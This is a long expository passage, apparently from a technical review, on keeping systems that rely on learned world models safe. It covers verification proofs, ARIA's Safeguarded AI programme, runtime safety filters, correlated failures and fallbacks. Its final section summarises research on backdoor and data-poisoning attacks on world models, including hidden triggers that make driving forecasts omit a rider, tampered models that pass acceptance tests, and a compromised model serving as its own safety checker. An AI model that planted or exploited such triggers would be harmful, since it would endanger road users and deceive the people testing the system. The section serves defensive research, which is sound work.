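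The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. For most tools, a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a verdict that none exists is hard to check. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, tools should output a proof of each such verdict that a much simpler program could check.

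### Proofs about a closed loop

Reachability analysis computes every state that a system could reach. It starts from the set of possible present states, applies the controller and the model to the whole set, enlarges the result to allow for model error, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the modelled system is safe. Robust model predictive control applies the same idea to planning. The planner uses an ordinary forecast but stays far enough from every limit that the model's errors would not take the system past it.

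Suppose an inspection drone flies towards a wall 10 m away. Once a second it chooses a movement u of at most 0.5 m, and a learned model predicts that its position x will become x + u. Wind adds an error d that the model does not predict, so the true next position is

x′ = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ w.

Let w be 0.1 m. If the drone followed a fixed plan without correcting its course, it could be 2 m off after 20 steps and would have to plan to stay 2 m from the wall. Correction reduces this a great deal. Let z be the planned position and v the planned movement, so that z′ = z + v, and let the drone undo half of any deviation at each step:

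u = v − 0.5(x − z).

The deviation e = x − z then follows the rule e′ = 0.5e + d. If e is no larger than 2w now, it is no larger than 0.5 × 2w + w = 2w at the next step. A drone that starts on its plan therefore never strays from it by more than 2w, or 0.2 m. If the planner keeps z at or below 9.8 m, the real drone never passes 10 m. The corrections can use up to 0.1 m of movement per step, which leaves the planner at most 0.4 m. Control engineers call these reduced limits tightened constraints.

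The planner must also have a safe option at every step. The drone can always plan to hover. A car has momentum, so each of its plans would have to end in a safe standstill. Otherwise, every option at some later step might lead to a crash.

Now suppose the error exceeds w. The drone is hovering at 9.8 m, as planned, when a steady wind starts to push it 0.15 m towards the wall each second. After one second it is at 9.95 m. After two, the deviation reaches 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.225 m, which is enough to hit the wall. A single gust that pushed the drone 0.3 m would have caused a collision at once, but the same gust would have been harmless if the drone had been halfway to the wall. An error above w doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof no longer rules one out.

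A larger w would protect the drone from stronger wind but restrict the movement it can plan. With w = 0.3 m, the planner has to stop at 9.4 m and can plan only 0.2 m of movement per step. With w = 0.5 m, the corrections may need all the available movement, which would leave none for the planned flight.

### Where the bound comes from

For a learned model, w must cover the prediction error for every state and action the system may encounter, including those missing from the recordings. A conformal bound that holds 99% of the time would fail about once every 100 seconds for this drone. To show by testing alone that the error exceeds w at most once in 100 million hours, engineers would need 300 million hours of flight in which it never does. By the rule of three, testing the complete system against a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take just as long.

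The proof still makes the evidence easier to collect. Every second of flight tests the bound, even with no wall nearby, so engineers don't have to wait for dangerous situations. They can also use physical arguments, for example by grounding the drone above a certain wind speed. Neither advantage applies to a forecast of whether somebody will step out from behind a van, where the only comparable limit is to assume that somebody always might.

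In traffic, a safety proof depends heavily on assumptions about other drivers. If an oncoming car can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it can move 4.5 m to the side in 1.5 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. An automated car that had to be provably safe against every such swerve could not use two-way roads. Engineers can instead assume that other drivers stay in their lanes, as most do, but the proof then applies only when that assumption holds.

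### Proofs that contain a learned model

Researchers have completed some closed-loop proofs in which the model is a network. One task in the 2026 competition concerns a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves in a vertical plane. A small network, trained to approximate the quadrotor's physics, predicts its motion. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that guarantees the quadrotor will settle if it falls at every step. Two tools resolved all 80 cases, confirming the property in 68 and refuting it in 12. These proofs apply to the network that approximates the quadrotor. To extend them to a real quadrotor, engineers would need a bound on the network's error, which is the same w as before.

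Another task uses networks that label states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no state labelled safe breaks a safety limit, and that the system always moves from one safe state to another. Three tools settled all 12 cases, half of which passed. The systems had between two and six state variables, far fewer than are needed to describe a street.

A third task is closer to the camera problem because its controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Since nobody can list all possible images, the designers attached a learned image generator to the controller. The generator produces a picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing other changes in the scene. A verifier can then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The 60 cases checked whether the controller's output stayed close to a simple linear approximation, and nine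 tools settled all of them. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a wet taxiway at sunset if the generator never learned to draw one.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building powerful AI systems around proofs of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. In the drone example, the world model is the equation for x′ with its bound on d, the specification is x ≤ 10, and the proof is the argument about 2w. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this pattern to much larger systems, with AI helping to write the models and find the proofs.

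The proposal is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI system that chooses the actions. Even if that system were an enormous network with unknown flaws, the verifier would reject any plan without a valid proof. This would answer a central objection from the dependability perspective, that people cannot understand such networks well enough to trust them.

Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols. Most of the dangers people worry about involve things like the human body, which nobody can model precisely enough and whose initial state nobody can fully measure. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had raised related doubts a year before the proposal, in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for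 Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They observed that learned components are most useful in open, changing environments, where some uncertainty is unknown during development. They also thought it unlikely that any learned model for a real application is free of failures. They therefore wanted guarantees about failure probabilities, supported by testing and operational data, instead of guarantees that failures cannot happen.

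Some replies appear in the plans of Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that Dalrymple launched. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann calls for models that can include "Knightian" uncertainty, where the modeller gives a range of possibilities without probabilities. The bound on the drone's error is a simple example. Such a model need not be accurate, as long as the range includes what happens. Ammann also calls for monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model, and describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers the combination. The proposed applications are mostly bounded, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

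These replies are strong where physics limits what can happen and a safe fallback exists, as with the drone, but much weaker on an open street. A range wide enough to include everything people might do leaves the car almost no permitted actions, and a monitor that detects the pedestrian only when she steps out may be too late. The critics' argument also applies to systems without proofs, though. A planner depends on assumptions about pedestrians even if they are unstated, and writing them down at least lets an assessor challenge them.

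### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It was also intended to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In April 2025, nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for such fields, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

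In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned strand to develop specialised AI for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the strand's £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

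ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million, all on cybersecurity, such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The existing projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it.

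The change makes sense for a programme with a year left, but it does little to answer the critics' main question. Manufacturers specify in detail how their processors behave, so a model of a running program can match reality much more closely than a model of traffic or patients. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce large proofs, but it would provide little evidence that anybody can write an adequate model of a street. The programme's leaders still hope to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as their tools improve.

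### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) needed about 20 person-years to prove that seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of C code, matched its specification. Ammann points out that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But the effort grew so quickly with program size that few developers attempted such proofs.

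AI has already made verifiers easier to build. A team of two at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, over two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues record no incorrect answers from it there. ARIA's new projects are supposed to find out whether AI can also write proofs for industrial software at a practical speed. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the agency's essay announcing the funding, treats this as an open question. The teams are to work in eight-week sprints so that they can keep adjusting their goals.

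A proof is usually much harder to find than to check, which is a good reason to expect that automating the search will save a lot of effort. For the drone, somebody had to come up with the margin of 2w, but checking it took one line of arithmetic. Engineers can also train a network to serve as a Lyapunov function and use a verifier to check it. An AI that searches for proofs does not need to be trustworthy, because a small, well-tested checker rejects its mistakes. This could make it possible to prove safety for larger networks and more complicated closed loops.

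Making proofs easier to produce does much less to establish that the model matches the world. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help examine them, for instance by looking for conditions that would break an assumption. For the drone, it could find the 0.2 m margin in seconds, but someone would still have to fly the drone in the wind to justify the 0.1 m.

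## How can a system stay safe when its world model is wrong?

The safety proof for the inspection drone holds only while the wind error stays within its bound, and for most learned predictors nobody can guarantee a useful bound. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that critical systems require a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Developers therefore need another part of the system to keep a wrong forecast from causing an accident. That part is useful only if it has information the world model lacks, or at least makes different mistakes.

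### A simple controller in reserve

The classic design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, such as a planner with a learned world model, runs the system most of the time, while a baseline controller simple enough for engineers to verify stands by. A decision module checks each action that the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller if the action could be unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for learned controllers because it limits what they may do without requiring anyone to verify them fully.

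The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the baseline controller can keep the system recoverable indefinitely. A car one metre from a wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s is no longer in a recoverable state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

Suppose the baseline controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, as in the left-turn example. A car at 10 m/s needs 13.3 m to stop, so it is only just recoverable when an obstacle is 13.3 m ahead. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before then, because the car keeps moving between checks. If the module checks ten times a second and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car may travel another metre and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need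 13.8 m to stop, so the module has to switch when the obstacle is 14.8 m away. On an icy road that allows a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s², the car needs 38 m to stop from 10 m/s, and a module that assumes a dry road will switch far too late.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies this switching logic as the main difficulty in building a Simplex system. One equation is enough for a car and a wall, but most systems have many more variables. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several solutions. Engineers can work out in advance a switching condition that covers the next control period. Checking it takes almost no computing time, but it may trigger the switch much earlier than necessary. Other designs check a whole sequence of commands during operation and use a stored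 safe sequence if the check does not finish in time.

In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. That may be acceptable for a short flight but not for an insulin pump worn all year. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add rules for returning control to the neural controller, which they retrain after it proposes an unsafe action. They test this design on an artificial pancreas, among other systems. The condition for returning control must be stricter than the one for taking over, or control may switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

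### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter can also adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it. One common kind uses a control barrier function h(x), which is positive when state x is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows only actions for which the next state x′ satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

No step may use up more than a fraction γ of the remaining margin, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. The filter picks the action closest to the planner's proposal among those that meet this condition.

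For the drone, let h be the distance to the wall and γ be 0.2. The drone moves u metres towards the wall each second, and wind may add up to 0.1 m. The condition becomes u ≤ 0.2h − 0.1. At 5 m from the wall the limit is 0.9 m, more than the drone can move in a second, so the filter changes nothing. At 2 m it reduces a planned movement of 0.5 m to 0.3 m. At 0.5 m it allows no forward movement, and at shorter distances it makes the drone back away. But if a steady wind adds 0.15 m a second instead of 0.1 m, a drone hovering at 0.5 m whose planner keeps commanding forward movement will hit the wall within five seconds.

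Distance alone would not work as h for a car, because once the distance is short, braking may no longer satisfy the condition. The function would have to measure something like the distance left after an emergency stop. Finding a suitable h gets much harder as the number of variables grows.

Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger's predictive safety filter avoids that search. At every step, an optimiser looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and leads to a known safe state. If it finds one, the system executes the first action and stores the rest. Otherwise, the system follows the last stored sequence. In the left turn, that sequence would stop the vehicle short of the crossing. The filter works if the safe state really is safe, the model's error stays within a stated bound and the optimiser finishes in time.

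These methods all take the present state as given, so a filter that uses the planner's map also inherits whatever the map leaves out.

### Simple guards for narrow conditions

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want the last line of defence to have its own, much simpler world model. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. A basic version uses radar and control laws based on the physics of braking, so engineers can assure it by conventional means within a "micro-ODD", a very narrow operating domain such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph.

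Emergency braking protects against few kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Emergency braking can also trigger when it shouldn't, either because the radar raised a false alarm or because the planner was already about to steer around the obstacle. Even when some response is needed, hard braking may be excessive, and the car behind may hit the braking car.

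Needless braking matters a great deal because the guard is so rarely needed. With the left-turn figures, the guard has a real miss to correct about once in a million hours. If it brakes needlessly in one turn in 10,000, at 20 turns an hour, it will do so every 500 hours, or 2,000 times for each miss. If more than about one in 2,000 of those stops caused an equally serious crash, the guard would do more harm than good.

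Bloomfield and Rushby propose defence in depth, with another layer between the planner and the emergency brake. Suppose the planner classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction at the last moment and stop the car violently. A separate safety system, with its own learned model, could detect an unidentified object earlier and make the car change lanes. Nobody can give strong assurance for this middle layer because it is also learned. But developers only need to show that it makes emergency braking rarer, which is much easier than showing that it prevents collisions. Nuclear power stations similarly use a limitation system to keep the plant within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act.

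They also suggest having several emergency guards, each for a different micro-ODD, and a selector that activates the right one. The selector would probably need machine learning, but they expect its task to be simple. This is plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise motorway roadworks, which sounds about as simple.

### Filters that work inside the world model

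Some hazards are hard to describe with a radar reading or an equation. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, and it may be too late to prevent this before the first sweet appears. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases from the world model itself. They labelled recorded images as failures or not, and trained a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when the internal state z shows a failure. They then used reinforcement learning in the model's rollouts to approximate

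V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where the maximum is over the robot's possible actions and z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst moment on the best path still open to the robot. If V is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. The same training produces a backup policy that tries to keep V high, and the filter switches to it when the proposed action would bring V below a small threshold. In one simulated sequence, two blocks had fallen over by step 28, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

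A policy trained on poor demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts on a real robot arm. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose stiffer bags behave differently from the Skittles bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, and that it needs some recordings of unsafe outcomes to learn from (theirs included 150 spills). *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method to let the user specify what to avoid with an image, without training a new filter for each hazard.

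A latent filter resembles Simplex, but engineers have not verified its switch or its backup policy, and both come from the model whose mistakes they are supposed to guard against. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by making the filter more cautious when the model may be wrong. In Seo and colleagues' block-pulling experiment, treating high ensemble disagreement as dangerous reduced failures, but the filter then overrode the robot's policy 38% of the time, up from 7%.

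Ensemble disagreement can also stay low when the model is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that crosses a slippery patch and moves 1.5 times as fast there as it ever did in training. The ensemble's predictions hardly diverged, and the car hit an obstacle. A car with the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts its threshold when successive safety values are inconsistent, also hit an obstacle. The values were consistent because they all came from the same wrong model.

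Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted state with the state the encoder infers from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then acts on the lowest V within that radius. When the car entered the slippery patch, the errors jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the world model camera images ten steps old, the best competing filter prevented only half as many failures. The calculation took about 40 ms per step, within the arm's 67 ms control cycle. But the filter reacts only to errors that have already happened, and Cao and Bansal give no formal guarantee of safety.

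Extra caution becomes very inefficient if the encoder has discarded information about the hazard. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a planner steering a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block that only the camera could detect. They compared three filters: one used the planner's internal state, another used a version of that state trained partly on safety labels, and the third had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. They used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of hazardous actions.

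| | No filter | Planner's state | State trained partly for safety | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions accepted | – | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazardous actions accepted, block hazards only | – | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions rejected | – | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended by hitting the block | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
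| Runs that ended by hitting a wall | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |

The filter on the planner's state met its 2% target on average but accepted 15% of the hazards that involved the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. It prevented many collisions, but only by stopping the ball so often that the planner reached about half as many goals.

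Mootz and colleagues also measure this problem without building a filter. They group similar states and actions into cells, then count the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least that share of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard. The share was about 96% for the planner's state and 45% for the separate encoder. A trained filter can distinguish actions within a cell, so these figures are useful for comparing encoders but do not predict how often a real filter will intervene.

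The separate encoder did much better, but the experiment covers only one simulated maze, and the 2% bound applies to random actions, not to those a planner picks. The backup was also unusually easy to trust, because a ball that has braked to a halt is safe for as long as it stays there. A second encoder can recover only what the sensors recorded, so it would not have helped Kim and colleagues measure the temperature of wax with an ordinary camera.

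### Learning the map but not the rule

*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and learns as little of the safety check as possible. A collision is an overlap between two shapes, so defining one does not require a neural network, but the car has no accurate map of where the shapes are. A network therefore uses the front camera to predict which surfaces are drivable and which areas other vehicles will occupy over the next four seconds. A fixed program then simulates the car following a proposed path and checks whether its centre or any of its corners leaves the road or enters an occupied area. If the path fails or comes within 0.4 m of a hazard, the planner generates another one, and the program switches to it if it is clearly better.

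One study tested a fixed program that judges driving paths from predicted maps, using 12,146 recorded driving scenes. It also trained a network on 66,385 labelled examples to judge paths from the same maps. The network did no better than the program, so keeping the rule readable did not reduce performance. An inspector can check the program in an afternoon, which nobody can do with the network.

The check itself is less impressive, catching only 79% of collisions and 63% of departures from the road on a set of difficult scenes, even with the true map. Its coarse grid and five test points probably account for some of the misses. Only 7% of its collision alarms and under 1% of its alarms for leaving the road were false. With predicted maps, the measured distance to the road's edge was off by 0.5 m on average, more than the 0.4 m that triggers an alarm. When used during driving, the program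 generated a second path in about a third of all scenes. It fixed serious violations in 53 scenes and introduced new ones in 9.

The program helped more in training than during driving. When Yu and colleagues used it to teach the planner which of its own paths were safe, the overall driving score rose by 0.92 points, compared with 0.30 for checking paths during driving. After that training, the check during driving brought no measurable gain. It still helped slightly with true maps, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the map. The occupancy maps also show only vehicles, so they would omit a pedestrian even in plain view. DriveReferee makes the rule trustworthy, but the check still depends on the same camera as the planner.

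### Why backups fail together

If a predictor misses one hazard in 10,000 and an independent guard also misses one in 10,000, both will miss the same hazard only once in 100 million. Engineers have long hoped to get very high reliability this way from less reliable components. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 700 of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on roughly 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. The programmers had made different mistakes, but often in the same difficult parts of the problem.

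Neural networks trained on the same recordings can fail together because they share gaps in the data as well as difficult inputs. In 2021 Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that their errors became less alike as their training methods and data diverged. Changing only the random seed made little difference. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that, on one benchmark, when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Language models aren't driving predictors, but the result gives reason to doubt that better models will make more independent mistakes.

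The maze experiment is closer to this problem. Its filter on the planner's state was worst at catching the block, the same hazard that the planner could not detect.

A small overlap is enough to spoil the calculation. In the left-turn example, the guard catches 99% of the pedestrians that the predictor misses, so 1% get past both. Suppose now that 10% of the predictor's misses have a cause that also defeats the guard, such as heavy rain, and that the guard still catches 99% of the rest. The share that gets past both is

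0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or about eleven times as much as before. To meet the same target, the predictor could miss only about 5 in a million hidden pedestrians instead of 5 in 100,000. Improving the guard would hardly help. If it caught 99.9% of the other cases, the total would fall only from 10.9% to 10.1%. Reducing the overlap from 10% to 1% would bring it down to 2%.

Engineers therefore gain more from making the guard different from the predictor than from making the guard better. A radar that measures the distance to the nearest surface differs from a camera-based predictor in its sensor, software and task. Such a guard might have made the Cruise taxi brake earlier behind the bus. But radar and cameras still share some causes of failure, such as the parked van that hides the pedestrian from both.

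Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, but they see no feasible way to show that the components fail independently. Testers can delete pedestrians from the predictor's output and count how often the guard still stops the car. This test takes little effort and is worth doing, but it overstates the guard's reliability because most of the deleted pedestrians will be in easy scenes. Real misses are concentrated in difficult scenes, where the guard is also most likely to fail.

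### Somewhere safe to go

Every guard needs a fallback state to bring the system to. A failed train can stop because signals keep other trains off its stretch of track, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit. Braking gently from 30 m/s, at 3 m/s², also takes 10 seconds and 150 m, and many driving predictors cover only six seconds. The shoulder is usually safer, but the car can't reach it safely without knowing whether the neighbouring lane is clear, and the component that provides this information may be the one that has failed. The planner can prepare a path to the shoulder while its sensors still work, but other traffic makes such a path out of date within seconds.

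A fallback also has to suit what has just happened. Pulling over was the wrong fallback for the Cruise taxi that had a pedestrian underneath it. Stopping can also endanger people far from the car. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

A whole fleet may need its fallback at the same moment. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests came in at once that some answers were late. Remote help is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but the whole fleet shares the same staff, and a city-wide event can overwhelm them.

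Some systems have to keep moving to stay safe. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the system's backup as a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. A walking robot also needs an active fallback. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), an external computer runs a latent filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid and sends the filtered commands to the robot's own walking controller. Leaving balance to that controller is sensible as long as it can cope if the external computer stops responding.

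Insulin pumps have one of the better fallbacks. If Control-IQ, which automatically adjusts a pump's dose, loses its glucose readings for about 20 minutes, it stops adjusting and returns to a background rate that the wearer and a doctor set beforehand. Stopping insulin altogether could lead to ketoacidosis within hours, and continuing to adjust the dose without readings could be worse. The preset rate is seldom ideal for a given hour, but it requires no forecast, and people relied on such rates for years before pumps could make predictions.

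## How does deliberate tampering change the problem?

The failure rates and backups described so far rest on the assumption that faults are accidental. An attacker can make a rare failure common by choosing the time, place and input.

In the left-turn example, the predictor may miss at most 5 in 100,000 hidden pedestrians. Suppose an attacker interferes in a share q of these encounters, and that the interference makes the predictor miss the pedestrian with probability s. If m is the accidental miss rate, the overall miss rate becomes

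(1 − q)m + qs.

If m, the miss rate without interference, is at its limit and interference causes a miss with probability s = 0.9, interference in one encounter in 18,000 is enough to double the miss rate. Testers can't estimate s, or the share of encounters with interference, q, from ordinary driving. If they record 60,000 encounters without a miss, they learn only about m, because nobody interfered in any of them. q depends on what people decide to do, so it can stay at zero for years and then jump within a week, possibly for every car with the same software.

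Redundancy also protects less against an attacker. The runtime guard catches 99% of the predictor's accidental misses, and in ordinary traffic the remaining 1% are rare coincidences. An attacker can search for those cases and needs only one that works repeatedly. Making the guard different from the predictor still helps, because the attacker may then have to deceive a radar as well as a camera. A guard that relies on the same world model adds little protection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, describe a "predictive safety illusion", in which a compromised model serves as the safety checker and makes a dangerous action look certified.

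Deliberate tampering threatens the dependability attribute of integrity, the absence of improper alterations. Engineers can largely check the integrity of conventional software by comparing the installed files with approved copies. Liu and colleagues list seven properties that a world model needs, but comparing files cannot establish several of them. For example, the model's internal state should match the real surroundings, and dangerous futures should not rank above safe ones. A misleading object beside the road can give a car's model a false internal state even when every file in the car is as the maker shipped it.

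### Where somebody can interfere

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, divides a system into six layers, from the encoder that reads the sensors to the memory, and describes how an attacker could interfere with each. Wang and colleagues add the feedback that a system collects for later training. The main points of exposure are these:

| Point of exposure | Who might reach it | What stays wrong after the interference ends |
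|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data suppliers, annotators, people whose uploads the developer collects | The trained model and any policy trained on its rollouts |
| Sensor and map input | People near the road, intruders in the car's network or the map service | Whatever the car has already done or stored |
| Stored state | Anyone who can alter the inputs or the car's software | False memories, until new observations correct them |
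| Model weights | The model's supplier, an employee, an intruder | Everything that depends on the weights |
| Updates | Anyone who can alter the driving logs or the delivery of new software | The updated model and later versions built on it |

How long an altered observation affects a model depends on the model's design. In a small test model, Parmar found that one altered observation disturbed the internal state 2.26 times as much as it disturbed a comparison model without memory. In another design that includes randomness, the ratio was 0.65.

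A developer who replaces a compromised world model also has to find and retrain every policy that learned from its rollouts, because the effects of tampering can persist in those policies.

### Effects on predicted images and plans

Researchers have attacked many kinds of world model in 2026, with demonstrated effects ranging from a distorted picture to a robot that fails its task. *BadWorld* (2026) is at the mild end because it demonstrates an effect only on predictions. Its altered input images look almost the same as the originals, but they make the generated futures collapse, change meaning or stop following the supplied controls.

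Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, altered the map and object-position inputs of two driving-video generators, DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2. Human raters judged up to 55% of the attacks successful, compared with 30% for GPT-5 using the same criteria. GPT-5 tended to miss videos in which each frame looked normal but the content changed over time, such as one where an oncoming bus became a truck. A developer who relied on automatic screening would have accepted many of these videos.

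Guo and colleagues also trained an object detector on altered DriveDreamer videos. Its accuracy score was 29.8, compared with 30.9 with unaltered generated videos and 30.2 with no generated videos, so adding the altered videos made the detector less accurate. In a planning test on recorded scenes, the average path error rose from 0.29 m to 0.33 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.19%. These effects are modest, given that the attacker had full access to the model.

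Tampering with training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes a driving system's forecasts omit a hazard. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, tampered with 5% of the examples used to fine-tune VaViM, an open video model that supplies forecasts to a path-planning module called VaVAM. The planning module was trained only on unaltered driving paths. The trigger was a delivery rider in a yellow helmet coming towards the car. When the rider appeared, the model's forecast omitted the rider in 92.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean data. In 86.2% of cases, the forecast omitted the rider and the planning module also chose a path that continued ahead when it should have given way, compared with 12.5% for the clean model.

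Ordinary acceptance tests would have favoured the tampered model, because it scored better than the clean one on image quality and path error when the trigger was absent. The combined failure was fairly specific to the trigger, occurring in only 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue. The exact percentages need caution because the appendix lists only 28 validation examples with the trigger for this model. Shuai and colleagues also judged planned paths on recorded scenes, so no car followed those paths, even in simulation.

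### Effects on actions

Tampering with world models has changed how machines behave in simulation. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied a scenario in which a developer downloads a world model with tampered weights and builds a controller on it using only clean data. A simulated walking robot scored 961 normally and 42 with the trigger in view. In an object-pushing task, the trigger cut the success rate from 82% to about 1%. Untampered models coped well with the same triggers, so the strange input alone did not explain the failures. Three of the four tampered models examined for signs of tampering were within the normal range on every check with clean data. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes a similar compromise of three model-based agents across four sets of simulated tasks.

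An attacker can also tamper with a world model's inputs and leave its weights untouched. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) altered 5% of the starting images supplied to an intact world model, and a policy trained in that model acquired a hidden trigger. When they ran the policy in the original simulator, it worked normally without the trigger and failed with it. With Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a much larger video model, between 0% and 100% of attempts produced a video of the dangerous action the attacker wanted, depending on the object, the instruction and the camera angle. The videos were also too unreliable to train a robot policy without much more engineering.

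An attack can also change the action while leaving the forecast almost unchanged. *BadWAM* (2026) shows this in simulation for models that output both a predicted future and an action. An operator watching the predicted video would see little wrong while the robot failed its task. *SteerTrace* (2026) reports that a single alteration per model could make robots fail across a whole set of simulated tasks and push their actions towards a chosen target. This is worse than random failure because the attacker gets some control over what the robot does.

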